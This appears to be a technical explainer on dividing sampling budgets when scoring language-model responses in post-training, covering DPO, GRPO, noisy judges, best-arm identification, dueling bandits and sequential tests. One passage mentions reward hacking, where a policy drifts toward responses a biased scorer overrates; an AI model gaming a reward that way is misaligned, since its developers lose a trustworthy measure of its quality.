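# Dividing a sampling budget to tell better model responses from worse ones

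## What is compared, and what each sample costs

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to give useful and correct answers, and much of the material for those stages is text the model itself has written. In the basic loop, the model (called the *policy* in reinforcement learning) samples several responses to a prompt. The responses are then scored by a program that checks the final answer, a second language model acting as a judge, or a person. An update to the model's weights makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

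Scores for model responses are noisy. A judge model that reads the same response twice may give it a 7 and then a 5. A model that finishes a half-written solution eight times may get it right four times, then six times in the next eight. One such noisy measurement is an *evaluation*, and the thing measured is a *candidate*, usually a whole response but sometimes a single step or action. More evaluations give a more precise estimate of a candidate's quality, but each one takes time and money that could go to another candidate or prompt. Anyone running the loop therefore has to trade *breadth* (how many different things the samples cover) against *depth* (how many samples each thing gets). Too little depth produces training data that too often ranks the worse response above the better one, while too little breadth produces accurate data but not much of it.

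### From scores to updates

Two training methods come up again and again in research on this problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and minimise

loss = −log σ( β · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] )

Here s(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model now gives response y to the probability a frozen reference copy gives it. The constant β controls how far the model can move from that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

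A *preference label* records that one response beats another. In the original method, people supply it. A label is *self-generated* when the verdict comes from the model in training or from samples of its own output. In both cases, the loss doesn't account for how certain the verdict was. Plain DPO treats every pair the same, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A wrong label can do more harm than a wasted one, because each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(β · [s(rejected) − s(chosen)]), which is large when the model currently ranks the pair against its label. This scaling is useful when the label is correct, but it gives a wrong label the most influence when the model already has the order right.

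Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without pairs. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model samples a group of k responses to one prompt, each response gets a reward r, and response i then has the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₖ)) / std(r₁, …, rₖ)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, over the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An older method, PPO, gets its baseline from a second network of about the same size as the model; GRPO gets it from the other responses, which is why it needs so many of them. If all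 sixteen rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the prompt teaches nothing (a *saturated group*).

### Three situations

What counts as breadth and what as depth depends on where the score comes from.

An exact checker gives the same verdict every time, so each response needs only one evaluation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, for example, the model puts its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format and a rule compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The *pass rate*, the probability that a response to a given prompt is correct, is still uncertain, and only more responses can estimate it more precisely. Breadth is therefore the number of prompts, and depth is the number of responses to each. DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step and 16 *rollouts* per question (a rollout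 is one run of the policy to the end, here one full response). This came to 512 responses per step, and about 5.3 million over the 10,400 steps that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the report. *DeepSeekMath* had used 64 responses per question. According to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, group-based methods often need about 16 for stable training. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) defines the batch size as the number of problems times the number of rollouts per problem, and treats the split between the two as a setting to tune.

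When the judge is noisy, judging the same response again gives new information. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers queried an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, four times on each pair of responses to general questions with no checkable answer. They averaged the scores, kept only the 66,000 pairs whose averages differed by more than 1, and used those pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response a judge would prefer. Breadth here is the number of candidates, and depth is the number of judge calls that each candidate or pair receives.

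The last situation concerns partial responses. An unfinished solution can't be checked against an answer key, but a model can finish it several times, and a program can check each ending, called a *continuation*. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled eight continuations after every step of a worked solution and estimated the step's quality as the share that reached the right answer. Breadth is the number of steps, and depth is the number of continuations from each step.

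| Source of the score | Breadth | Depth | What one more sample at the same spot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Prompts | Responses per prompt | A new response with a settled verdict |
| Noisy judge | Candidates | Judge calls per candidate | Another opinion on the same response |
| Continuations of a partial response | Steps | Continuations per step | Another right or wrong ending |

### The bill

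One expression covers all three, with candidates counted per prompt and evaluations per candidate:

total cost = prompts × candidates × (cost of producing one + evaluations × cost of each)

The ratio of the two costs inside the brackets largely determines how many extra judge calls each response can get when fewer responses are sampled. If a response costs ten units and a judge call costs one, a budget of 110 units covers ten responses with one call each or five responses with twelve calls each. Halving the number of responses therefore allows eleven more calls for each one that remains. If a call costs as much as a response, halving the number allows only two more.

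With an exact checker, the second term is close to zero, and almost all the sampling compute goes to generating responses. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step, with the highest figure for tasks with long outputs. A small-scale test in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found a lower share, but still at least half. Once the batch was large enough, generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts, so the number of rollouts is a reasonable proxy for generation time.

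Judge calls seem cheap compared with human grading. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts a human judgement at $5 and a judge call at a cent or less, so grading 10,000 responses costs $50,000 by hand and about $100 by machine, or $1,000 with ten calls per response. The amount of computation judging takes relative to generation varies a lot. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a large judge model raised training time from 8.8 to 11.7 hours, or by about a third. The run with the judge also used five graphics processors instead of four, so processor-hours rose from 35 to 58.5, or by two thirds.

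The choice of judge can matter more than the number of calls. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that generates its verdicts with a small trained scorer built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The scorer used 2.33 judge-hours, compared with 24.98 for the larger judge, and the policy trained with it scored higher on a science benchmark (0.643 against 0.594). In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two inexpensive judges per response cost $4.46 over a training run, while a single stronger judge, GPT-4o, cost $18.42 and produced a weaker policy. Adding the second inexpensive judge doubled the median delay per batch, from 1.01 to 2.06 seconds, but only because the implementation queried the two judges one after the other.

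The formula leaves out some calls. *RubricEM* (2026) trains a research agent on open-ended questions, and each question first needs its own rubric, a list of criteria for the judge. A batch of 32 questions takes 32 calls to write the rubrics and 256 to score the responses, which works out to eight responses per question, each scored once. Having to make a fixed number of calls per prompt slightly favors sampling more candidates on fewer prompts.

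For partial responses, nearly all the compute goes to the second term, evaluation, because the steps already exist and each evaluation requires a rollout. The simplest method samples continuations from every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the sampling by using binary search to find the first mistake. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, it searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first. It then repeats the process within that half. A 16-step solution therefore needs continuations from about four places instead of sixteen.

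### Error that shrinks and error that stays

More depth reduces only *sampling error*, the error that comes from chance variation between readings. The standard error of an average of n readings is the standard deviation of one reading divided by √n, so it shrinks as samples accumulate. Saha and colleagues model a judge's score as a true score plus noise that averages to zero. Their illustrative variances are about 0.0001 for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and about 10 for an answer on what makes leadership effective. Bringing the standard error down to half a point takes only one call for the arithmetic answer but 40 for the leadership answer.

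*Systematic error* does not shrink with more samples, and the zero-mean model assumes it is absent. Lambert mentions two well-known sources in judges such as GPT-4, which tend to favor longer responses and responses that resemble their own. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by 0.3 points, but the judge adds 0.5 to the longer one, with noise of standard deviation 1 on every call. Averaging more calls reduces the noise but not the bias, so the judge picks the wrong response 56% of the time with one call each and 92% of the time with a hundred calls each.

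Exact checkers can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the wrong grade, and rechecking won't catch the error.

A change of design can sometimes turn systematic error into sampling error, which averaging reduces. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so DeepSeek's developers randomised the order on each of their four calls. The bias then favours different responses on different calls and partly averages out. If the four draws are independent, one pair in eight still has the same order all four times, which strict alternation would avoid. Training makes any remaining bias more dangerous, because the policy drifts toward responses that the scorer overrates (*reward hacking*). DeepSeek's developers gave this as their reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks, and they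 used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

### Two partial responses, 60% against 50%

Now suppose there is no systematic error, and two partial solutions to the same problem lead to the right answer 60% and 50% of the time. The *gap* between them, written Δ, is 0.10. If we compare them by sampling continuations, how often will we rank them in the wrong order?

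Take eight continuations from each, as in *Math-Shepherd*, and let X and Y be the numbers of successes from the better and the worse one. Both follow binomial distributions. If a coin flip settles ties, the chance of a wrong order is

P(wrong) = P(Y > X) + ½ · P(Y = X) = 0.255 + ½ · 0.182 = 0.346

or about one time in three. (The two probabilities come from adding up the binomial terms over every possible value of X.) Guessing would give one in two, so sixteen full rollouts have bought rather little.

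For a hundred continuations each, the normal approximation is easier. The difference between the two observed success rates averages 0.10, with standard deviation

√( (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 ) = √0.0049 = 0.07

The order is wrong when that difference falls below zero, which is 0.10 / 0.07 = 1.43 standard deviations below its mean. Under a normal distribution, this happens about 7.7% of the time. With 8 continuations from each instead of 100, the same formula gives 34.3%, close to the exact figure. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes about 133 continuations from each.

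The number of continuations needed to tell two responses apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their success rates, so halving the gap quadruples the number. For success rates of 55% and 50%, holding the error at 8% takes about 400 continuations per response. A *near tie*, a pair too close to separate with few samples, can use up almost any budget. *Math-Shepherd* had around 440,000 solutions to annotate, so each step position requires up to 3.5 million rollouts at eight continuations per solution, and would require up to 44 million at a hundred.

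For convenience, Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on a coarser label, under which a step counts as good if at least one of its eight continuations succeeds. In the example, both partial solutions would pass that test 99.5% of the time. The coarse label is far more stable, but it measures whether the model can still reach a correct answer from a step and gives almost no information about which of two workable steps is better.

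Errors on near ties also do the least harm. Choosing the 50% solution over the 60% one lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, while choosing a 30% solution over a 90% one would lower it by sixty. Eight continuations per solution put the second pair in the wrong order only about 3 times in 1,000. That is more continuations than the easy pair needs and far too few for the hard one. Elimination methods address this by sampling all the candidates a little, dropping those that are clearly behind, and using the remaining samples on the rest.

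## Theorems on finding the best of several candidates

Elimination methods come from the study of *best-arm identification*, the problem of using noisy samples to find the option with the highest mean. An "arm" is the lever of a slot machine whose average payout the player doesn't know. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, date the problem to the 1950s. For model responses, each arm is a candidate and each pull is one evaluation.

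Suppose there are K candidates. Each evaluation of candidate i returns a number between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean μᵢ, and one candidate has the highest mean, μ*. The gap of candidate i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ. An algorithm uses the results so far to pick the next candidate to evaluate, and at the end it names one candidate as the best. There are two versions of the problem:

- *Fixed budget*: the algorithm gets n evaluations and should name the wrong candidate as rarely as possible.
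- *Fixed confidence*: the algorithm may be wrong with probability at most δ, whatever the true means are, and should use as few evaluations as possible on average.

The first version applies when a training loop is limited to 240 judge calls per prompt. The second applies when a team wants to pick the best candidate 95% of the time and will make as many judge calls as that takes.

Much of bandit theory instead aims to earn as much reward as possible while sampling. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments on severely ill patients, every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss. When a company tests cosmetics before a launch, only the product it finally sells matters. Grading responses before a training update is like the cosmetics trial, since a judge call on a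 bad response costs no more than one on a good response.

The standard algorithm for earning reward, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), always samples the candidate with the highest value of

average score so far + √(a / number of evaluations so far)

The second term is a bonus for candidates with few evaluations. With the usual choice of a, about ln n, UCB soon concentrates on the apparent leader and evaluates an inferior candidate only about ln(n)/Δ² times. This earns a lot of reward, but the probability of naming the wrong candidate falls only as a power of n. Audibert and colleagues show that this probability can fall exponentially if a grows in proportion to n, but the right proportion depends on the gaps, which nobody knows beforehand. If a is too small and the best candidate has a run of bad early scores, UCB may stop sampling it and never correct the mistake. If a is very large,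 UCB in effect splits the budget equally.

Some researchers have disagreed about whether to use UCB to select prompts for language models. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, treated candidate prompts as arms and considered both UCB and elimination methods. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, objected to using UCB for this task because only the prompt chosen at the end matters.

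### Why the cost grows as 1/Δ²

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its mean. Suppose two candidates with gap Δ get m evaluations each. The difference between their averages is a sum of 2m independent terms, each confined to an interval of length 1/m. A wrong order requires this sum to fall short of its mean by at least Δ, so

P(wrong order) ≤ exp( −2Δ² / (2m · 1/m²) ) = exp(−m·Δ²)

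Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives m = ln(1/δ) / Δ². For the two partial solutions with success rates of 60% and 50%, an error rate of 5% requires 300 continuations of each, compared with 133 by the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher figure because it holds for every distribution between 0 and 1 and every sample size. For a judge that scores from 1 to 10, a difference of half a point is a gap of 0.056 after rescaling, and the inequality gives about 970 calls per response.

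With more than two candidates, ruling out candidate i takes on the order of 1/Δᵢ² evaluations. The usual measure of a problem's hardness adds these up over the inferior candidates:

H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²

Suppose that of eight partial solutions, one has a success rate of 60%, one has 50% and six have 20%. The runner-up contributes 1/0.1² = 100 to H, and the six weak ones contribute a total of 6/0.4² = 37.5, so almost three quarters of the difficulty comes from the near tie between the top two. An equal split gives every candidate as many samples as the runner-up needs, so the total number of samples scales with 8/0.1² = 800.

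Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, calculated H for real comparisons, where one evaluation is a score on one test question. For finding the best of 154 models on the AlpacaEval benchmark, H is 966. Without GPT4-turbo, H rises to 4,462, which can only happen if that model was the clear leader and the rest are closer together. For finding the best of 205 prompts on grade-school mathematics problems, H is 107,445, about two thirds of the 160,720 evaluations needed to run every prompt on every question. When one policy samples many responses to the same prompt, many of them are probably nearly as good as the best, which makes the problem more like comparing the 205 prompts than the 154 models.

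### Three ways to eliminate

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions*, proposed Successive Elimination for the fixed-confidence version. It is a *racing algorithm*, meaning that it samples candidates in parallel and drops each one once it is confidently worse:

1. Evaluate every surviving candidate once.
2. After t rounds, compute a margin of error αₜ = √( ln(c·K·t²/δ) / t ), where c is a constant greater than 4.
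3. Drop every candidate whose average is at least 2αₜ below the leader's.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the averages stay within αₜ of their true means in every round. When this holds, the best candidate is never eliminated, and every other candidate eventually is, because αₜ shrinks toward zero. The total number of evaluations is on the order of Σ ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ², which is H up to a logarithmic factor.

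However, the margin is very wide when samples are few. With eight candidates, δ = 5% and c = 5, 2αₜ stays above 1 until round 60. Before then, the algorithm can't drop a candidate that always scores 0, even if the leader always scores 1. A budget of 240 evaluations runs out at round 30, so Successive Elimination would split it equally among all eight. The six weak candidates in the example, 40 points behind the leader, would typically survive for about 475 rounds.

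Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues designed for a fixed budget, uses no margin at all. It runs in K − 1 phases and drops the candidate with the lowest average at the end of each. By the end of phase k, each survivor has received

nₖ = (n − K) / ( L · (K + 1 − k) ), rounded up, with L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

evaluations. For eight candidates and 240 evaluations, the running totals are 14, 15, 18, 21, 27, 35 and 53, so the first candidate to go has had 14 evaluations and the two finalists have had 53 each. The error bound is

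P(error) ≤ K(K − 1)/2 · exp( −(n − K) / (L · H₂) )

H₂ is closely related to H. It is the largest value of i/Δᵢ², where i is a candidate's rank from best to worst and the best candidate is given the same gap as the runner-up. In the example, H₂ is 2/0.1² = 200. Audibert and colleagues also ran simulations on seven sets of 4 to 30 candidates, with budgets roughly equal to the hardness. In every case, Successive Rejects made substantially fewer errors than both an equal split and a racing algorithm.

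Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced Sequential Halving, which game-playing programs also use. It divides the budget equally among log₂K rounds, splits each round's share equally among the survivors, and drops the worse half at the end of the round. With eight candidates and 240 evaluations, there are three rounds of 80:

- Round 1: eight candidates get 10 evaluations each, and four go through.
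- Round 2: four candidates get 20 more each, and two go through.
- Round 3: two candidates get 40 more each, and the better one wins.

The finalists therefore receive 70 evaluations each, compared with 30 under an equal split. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) gives the error bound of Karnin and colleagues as

P(error) ≤ 3·log₂K · exp( −n / (8·log₂K·H₂) )

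The table applies the normal approximation to the eight partial solutions. Sequential Halving can rank the finalists by all 70 scores or only by the 40 from the last round, and this choice matters about as much as which algorithm is used.

| Method, 240 evaluations | Evaluations of the first to go | Evaluations behind the final choice, per finalist | Chance of missing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
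| Equal split | – | 30 | 22% |
| Successive Rejects | 14 | 53 | 15% |
| Sequential Halving, last round only | 10 | 40 | 18% |
| Sequential Halving, all rounds | 10 | 70 | 12% |

The bounds are far more pessimistic. In this example, Sequential Halving with all rounds pooled would reach a 5% error with about 460 evaluations. The theorem for Successive Rejects guarantees 5% only from about 2,800 evaluations, and the theorem for Sequential Halving only from about 25,000. The factor in front of the exponential grows as log K in the halving bound, instead of K² in the Successive Rejects bound, which is an advantage when there are very many candidates. These theorems show how the required number of evaluations depends on the gaps and the number of candidates, but they are a poor way to choose a budget for eight responses.

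Both fixed-budget algorithms evaluate every surviving candidate the same number of times, which wastes evaluations when some scores are much noisier than others, as in Saha and colleagues' examples. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* adapts Sequential Halving to this case by evaluating each candidate a number of times proportional to its variance.

The guarantees also cover only the winner, whereas a preference label needs a loser too. In the example, a label that ranks the winner above the runner-up is wrong about 12% of the time. A label that ranks the winner above a candidate dropped in the first round is almost always right, even though it is based on few evaluations, because the true gap between the two is usually large.

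### How much better an algorithm could do

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, defined comparable measures of difficulty for the two versions. For fixed confidence, the measure is the number of evaluations per unit of ln(1/δ) that the best possible algorithm needs as δ becomes small. For a fixed budget, it is the corresponding number when the error falls exponentially with n. They then derived lower bounds on these measures.

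Garivier and Kaufmann found the exact fixed-confidence limit in 2016. In the form that Tirinzoni and Degenne (2022), in *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification*, give, it is

expected evaluations ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)) / I, where I = max over w of min over λ of Σ wᵢ · KL(μᵢ, λᵢ)

Here w is a way of dividing the evaluations among the candidates, and λ is any set of means under which a different candidate would be best. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly samples from one distribution become distinguishable from samples from another. The minimum over λ finds the alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum over w finds the division of evaluations that makes this hardest case as easy as possible to rule out.

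Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm is based on this formula. It plugs in the current averages to compute the ideal division w, then evaluates a candidate that has fallen behind its share. It stops once a likelihood ratio rules out every alternative in which another candidate is the best. As δ approaches zero, the expected number of evaluations matches the lower bound. Tirinzoni and Degenne add elimination to algorithms of this type, which mainly reduces computation, and prove that it never increases the number of evaluations.

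For success rates of 60% and 50% and δ = 5%, the lower bound is about 420 evaluations, or 210 per candidate. The 133 from the normal approximation is lower because it assumes the gap is known in advance to be 0.10. A fixed-confidence algorithm has to be right 95% of the time for every possible gap, including much smaller ones, so it needs more evaluations.

For a fixed budget, Audibert and colleagues proved that, with pass-or-fail scores whose means aren't too close to 0 or 1, no algorithm's error can fall faster than exp(−c·n/H₂) for some constant c. This holds even for an algorithm that knows all the means and only has to match them to the candidates. In 2016, Carpentier and Locatelli proved that no algorithm can achieve an error of about exp(−n/H) on every problem, though researchers had assumed for years that one could. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial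 Exploration* (2025) states that their lower bound is on the order of exp(−n/(ln K · H)). The factor ln K is roughly the penalty for not knowing H, because UCB avoids it when its exploration bonus is tuned to the true H. With eight candidates, the factor is about 2.

In 2022, Qin asked whether the fixed-budget version has a *complexity*, meaning a lower bound that a single algorithm attains on every problem. In 2023, Degenne showed that in some cases it has none. According to *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), these cases include two candidates with pass-or-fail scores and large enough sets of candidates with normally distributed scores. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (July 2026) proved that there is no complexity for three or more candidates whenever the scores come from a one-parameter natural exponential family.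 That class includes pass-or-fail scores and normal scores with a known variance, which are the usual models of a checker or a judge.

The practical effect seems limited. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that a fixed-budget algorithm needs no more evaluations than a fixed-confidence one, up to logarithmic factors. But no allocation rule is best for every pattern of gaps between candidates. Dropping half of eight candidates after 10 evaluations each works well when the best has one close rival and six weak ones. It is riskier when all eight are nearly equal, because the best could easily be among those dropped.

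### Settling for almost the best

Many of the evaluations go to separating candidates that hardly differ, so accepting any candidate within ε of the best reduces the number needed. Even-Dar and colleagues modify Successive Elimination to do this. Their version also stops once every remaining candidate has had about ln(k/δ)/ε² evaluations, where k is the number of candidates remaining, and returns the one with the highest average. A candidate whose gap Δ from the best is smaller than ε then adds about 1/ε² to H instead of 1/Δ². If the runner-up in the example had a success rate of 59% instead of 50%, it would add 10,000 to H under the original algorithm, but only about 44 with ε = 0.15.

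Their second algorithm, Median Elimination, drops the worse half of the candidates in every phase. The tolerance starts at ε/4 and shrinks by a quarter each phase, so the tolerances add up to at most ε. An equal split with the same guarantee takes on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(K/δ) evaluations, while Median Elimination takes on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ), which is the best possible up to a constant. It avoids the extra ln K because, in each phase before the last, it's enough for some nearly-best candidate to finish above the median, even if the best candidate doesn't come first.

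Sequential Halving gives a similar guarantee without anyone choosing ε. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that the probability of ending up more than ε below the best is at most

3·log₂K · exp( −ε²·n / (32·K·log₂K) )

The algorithm does not use ε, so the bound applies to a single run for every value of ε at once. Even when a run fails to find the best candidate, it will tend to return one that is nearly as good, given enough evaluations.

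Some tasks only require a candidate that is convincingly above a fixed target, even if it isn't close to the best. Li, Jun and colleagues (2026) study the search for such a candidate. If m of the K candidates exceed the target by the same amount Δ and the rest don't exceed it, their measure of difficulty is at most K·σ²/(m·Δ²), where σ² is the variance of one evaluation. The problem therefore gets easier as more candidates exceed the target, whereas best-arm identification gets harder when several candidates are nearly tied for best. Their algorithm spends about a third of the budget on a first round that evaluates all candidates equally, then halves the number of candidates, and reserves at least a third of the budget for whichever candidate currently looks most likely to exceed the target. On some problems, an equal split needs more evaluations than this algorithm by a factor proportional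 to K, and Sequential Halving needs more by a factor of log K.

This relaxation loses very little when the goal is to choose a response to imitate. It helps less with preference pairs, because two near-equal responses still have to be ranked. Discarding such a pair, as DeepSeek's developers did, avoids the extra sampling needed to rank it.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Judges often compare two responses directly instead of giving each a score. The theory of *dueling bandits* covers this case. Each evaluation is a duel between candidates i and j, which i wins with unknown probability pᵢⱼ. The gap of a pair is the distance between pᵢⱼ and 1/2. The natural definition of the best candidate is the *Condorcet winner*, which beats every other candidate more than half the time.

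A Condorcet winner can exist even when the other candidates have no consistent order. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a cycle in human votes on vision tasks from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three. The existence of a Condorcet winner was the only standard structural assumption that held in every dataset they checked.

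With a Condorcet winner, cycles among the rest do no harm to a knockout tournament. Any candidate that truly loses to another can't be the winner, and the winner gets through every round as long as its own duels come out right. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, build a fixed-confidence algorithm on this idea. It needs on the order of

(K/Δ²) · ( ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ) )

duels, and they prove a worst-case lower bound that is the same except for the ln(1/Δ) term. But Δ is the smallest gap between any two candidates. If two mediocre responses meet in an early round and are almost equal, the tournament can spend most of its duels on a match that has no bearing on the winner. Wang and Ding avoid this by capping the length of duels, which requires knowing a lower limit on the winner's own gaps.

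Without a Condorcet winner, more sampling doesn't help find the best candidate. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the judge makes no errors. In a knockout, one candidate sits out the first match. If A and B play first, A wins and then loses to C. The other two arrangements work the same way, so the candidate that sat out always wins. Training on all three pairs with DPO doesn't work either, since DPO gives each response y a single score s(y), and no three scores can satisfy s(A) > s(B), s(B) > s(C) and s(C) > s(A).

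One alternative is the *Borda winner*, the candidate with the highest average probability of beating the others. It always exists, apart from ties, but it can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because it averages 69.5% to A's 51%. B's advantage comes entirely from beating C, so the Borda winner depends on which other responses the policy sampled.

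Duels can also differ in price. Gharat and colleagues let each candidate have its own cost cᵢ and charge cᵢ + cⱼ for a duel. For a permitted error rate δ, they prove that

expected cost ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) · Σ 1 / max over j of [ d(pᵢⱼ, ½) / (cᵢ + cⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over the inferior candidates i, the maximum is over opponents j that beat i, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a win-or-lose outcome. The formula implies that the cheapest way to rule out a candidate may not involve the eventual winner. Suppose candidate i costs 1 and loses 60% of its duels with a winner that costs 10. It also loses 65% of its duels with another candidate that costs 1. At δ = 5%, ruling it out costs about 880 with the expensive opponent and about 70 with the cheap one. Their algorithm, which works like Track-and-Stop, approaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. The costs in their problem come from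 querying different models. When one policy has already written all the responses, a duel costs one judge call whichever two responses are in it, and most of this advantage disappears.

### Assumptions that a language-model judge breaks

The basic theorems assume that each evaluation has independent noise, that a candidate's mean score stays the same, and that this mean is the quality of interest. Judges' scores meet these assumptions less well than checked continuations from a frozen policy, which come close to meeting all three when the quality of interest is the chance of reaching the right answer.

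Whether calls are independent depends on how they are set up. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word every time, repeated calls return nearly the same verdict, so ten of them give little more information than one. If calls share a generated rubric, any mistake in it affects all of them. Some dependence can help, though. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on similar test questions are strongly correlated, and they used this to predict scores they hadn't measured.

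Means can shift for several reasons. The success rate of a partial solution depends on the policy that finishes it, so a weight update makes earlier counts out of date. If a judge sees all the surviving responses in one prompt and grades them against each other, dropping one may change the scores of the rest. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that a candidate's score doesn't depend on which others remain.

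The third assumption is the most serious problem. All these algorithms look for the candidate with the highest mean score, which may not be the best response if the judge gives higher scores to long responses or to its own style. More calls can then make the wrong choice more likely, as in the earlier example. Elimination can add to the problem even at the same budget. If the judge overrates long responses, the algorithm tends to drop good short ones in the first round and use the remaining evaluations to compare the long ones.

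## Theorems on when to stop sampling a comparison

Once only two responses are left, we must decide when to stop asking the judge which one is better. Using a fixed number of votes wastes calls on pairs that were already clear after five votes. With a *sequential test*, we check the votes as they arrive and stop when the evidence suffices. Wald (1945) introduced the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

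The SPRT decides between two fully specified hypotheses. Suppose that under hypothesis A, the judge votes for response A 70% of the time, and under hypothesis B, only 30% of the time. After every vote, the test computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = P(votes so far, if hypothesis A is true) / P(votes so far, if hypothesis B is true)

The test chooses A if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, chooses B if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α), and otherwise takes another vote. Here α is the target probability of choosing A when hypothesis B is true, and β is the target probability of choosing B when hypothesis A is true.

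The thresholds come from a bound on the error rates. Each vote sequence that ends with the test choosing A is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B, so the same holds for the total probability of these sequences. That total can't exceed 1 under A, so it can't exceed α/(1 − β) under B. With both targets at 5%, this bound is 5.3%, slightly over the target. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) note in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the two true error rates never add up to more than α + β, so at most one of them can exceed its target. Thresholds of 1/α and β guarantee that both error rates meet their targets.

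### A lead of four votes

At 5% error, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. A vote for A multiplies Λ by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and a vote for B multiplies it by 3/7. Opposite votes cancel, so only the lead d matters:

Λ = (7/3)^d, with (7/3)³ = 12.7 and (7/3)⁴ = 29.6

The rule is therefore to stop as soon as either response leads by four votes.

If the true chance is 70%, the procedure gets the order wrong 3.3% of the time. Every sequence that ends with A four ahead has a mirror image that ends with B four ahead, and the first is 29.6 times as probable as the second, so the error rate is 1/(1 + 29.6). This is below 5% because Λ jumps from 12.7 to 29.6, overshooting the threshold.

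Each vote moves the lead by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The final lead averages 4 × (0.967 − 0.033) = 3.74, so the test takes 3.74/0.4 = 9.3 votes on average. A fixed majority vote needs 19 votes for the same error rate.

When each response is equally likely to win a vote, this division fails because the lead has no drift. But the square of the lead grows by an average of 1 per vote and equals 16 when the test ends, so the test takes 16 votes on average. Either response is equally likely to be declared the winner. About one in twenty of these evenly matched comparisons takes more than 40 votes.

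| True chance of a vote for A | Average votes | Wrong order | Wrong order with 19 fixed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 70% | 9.3 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 13.4 | 16% | 19% |
| 55% | 15.2 | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 16.0 | coin flip | coin flip |

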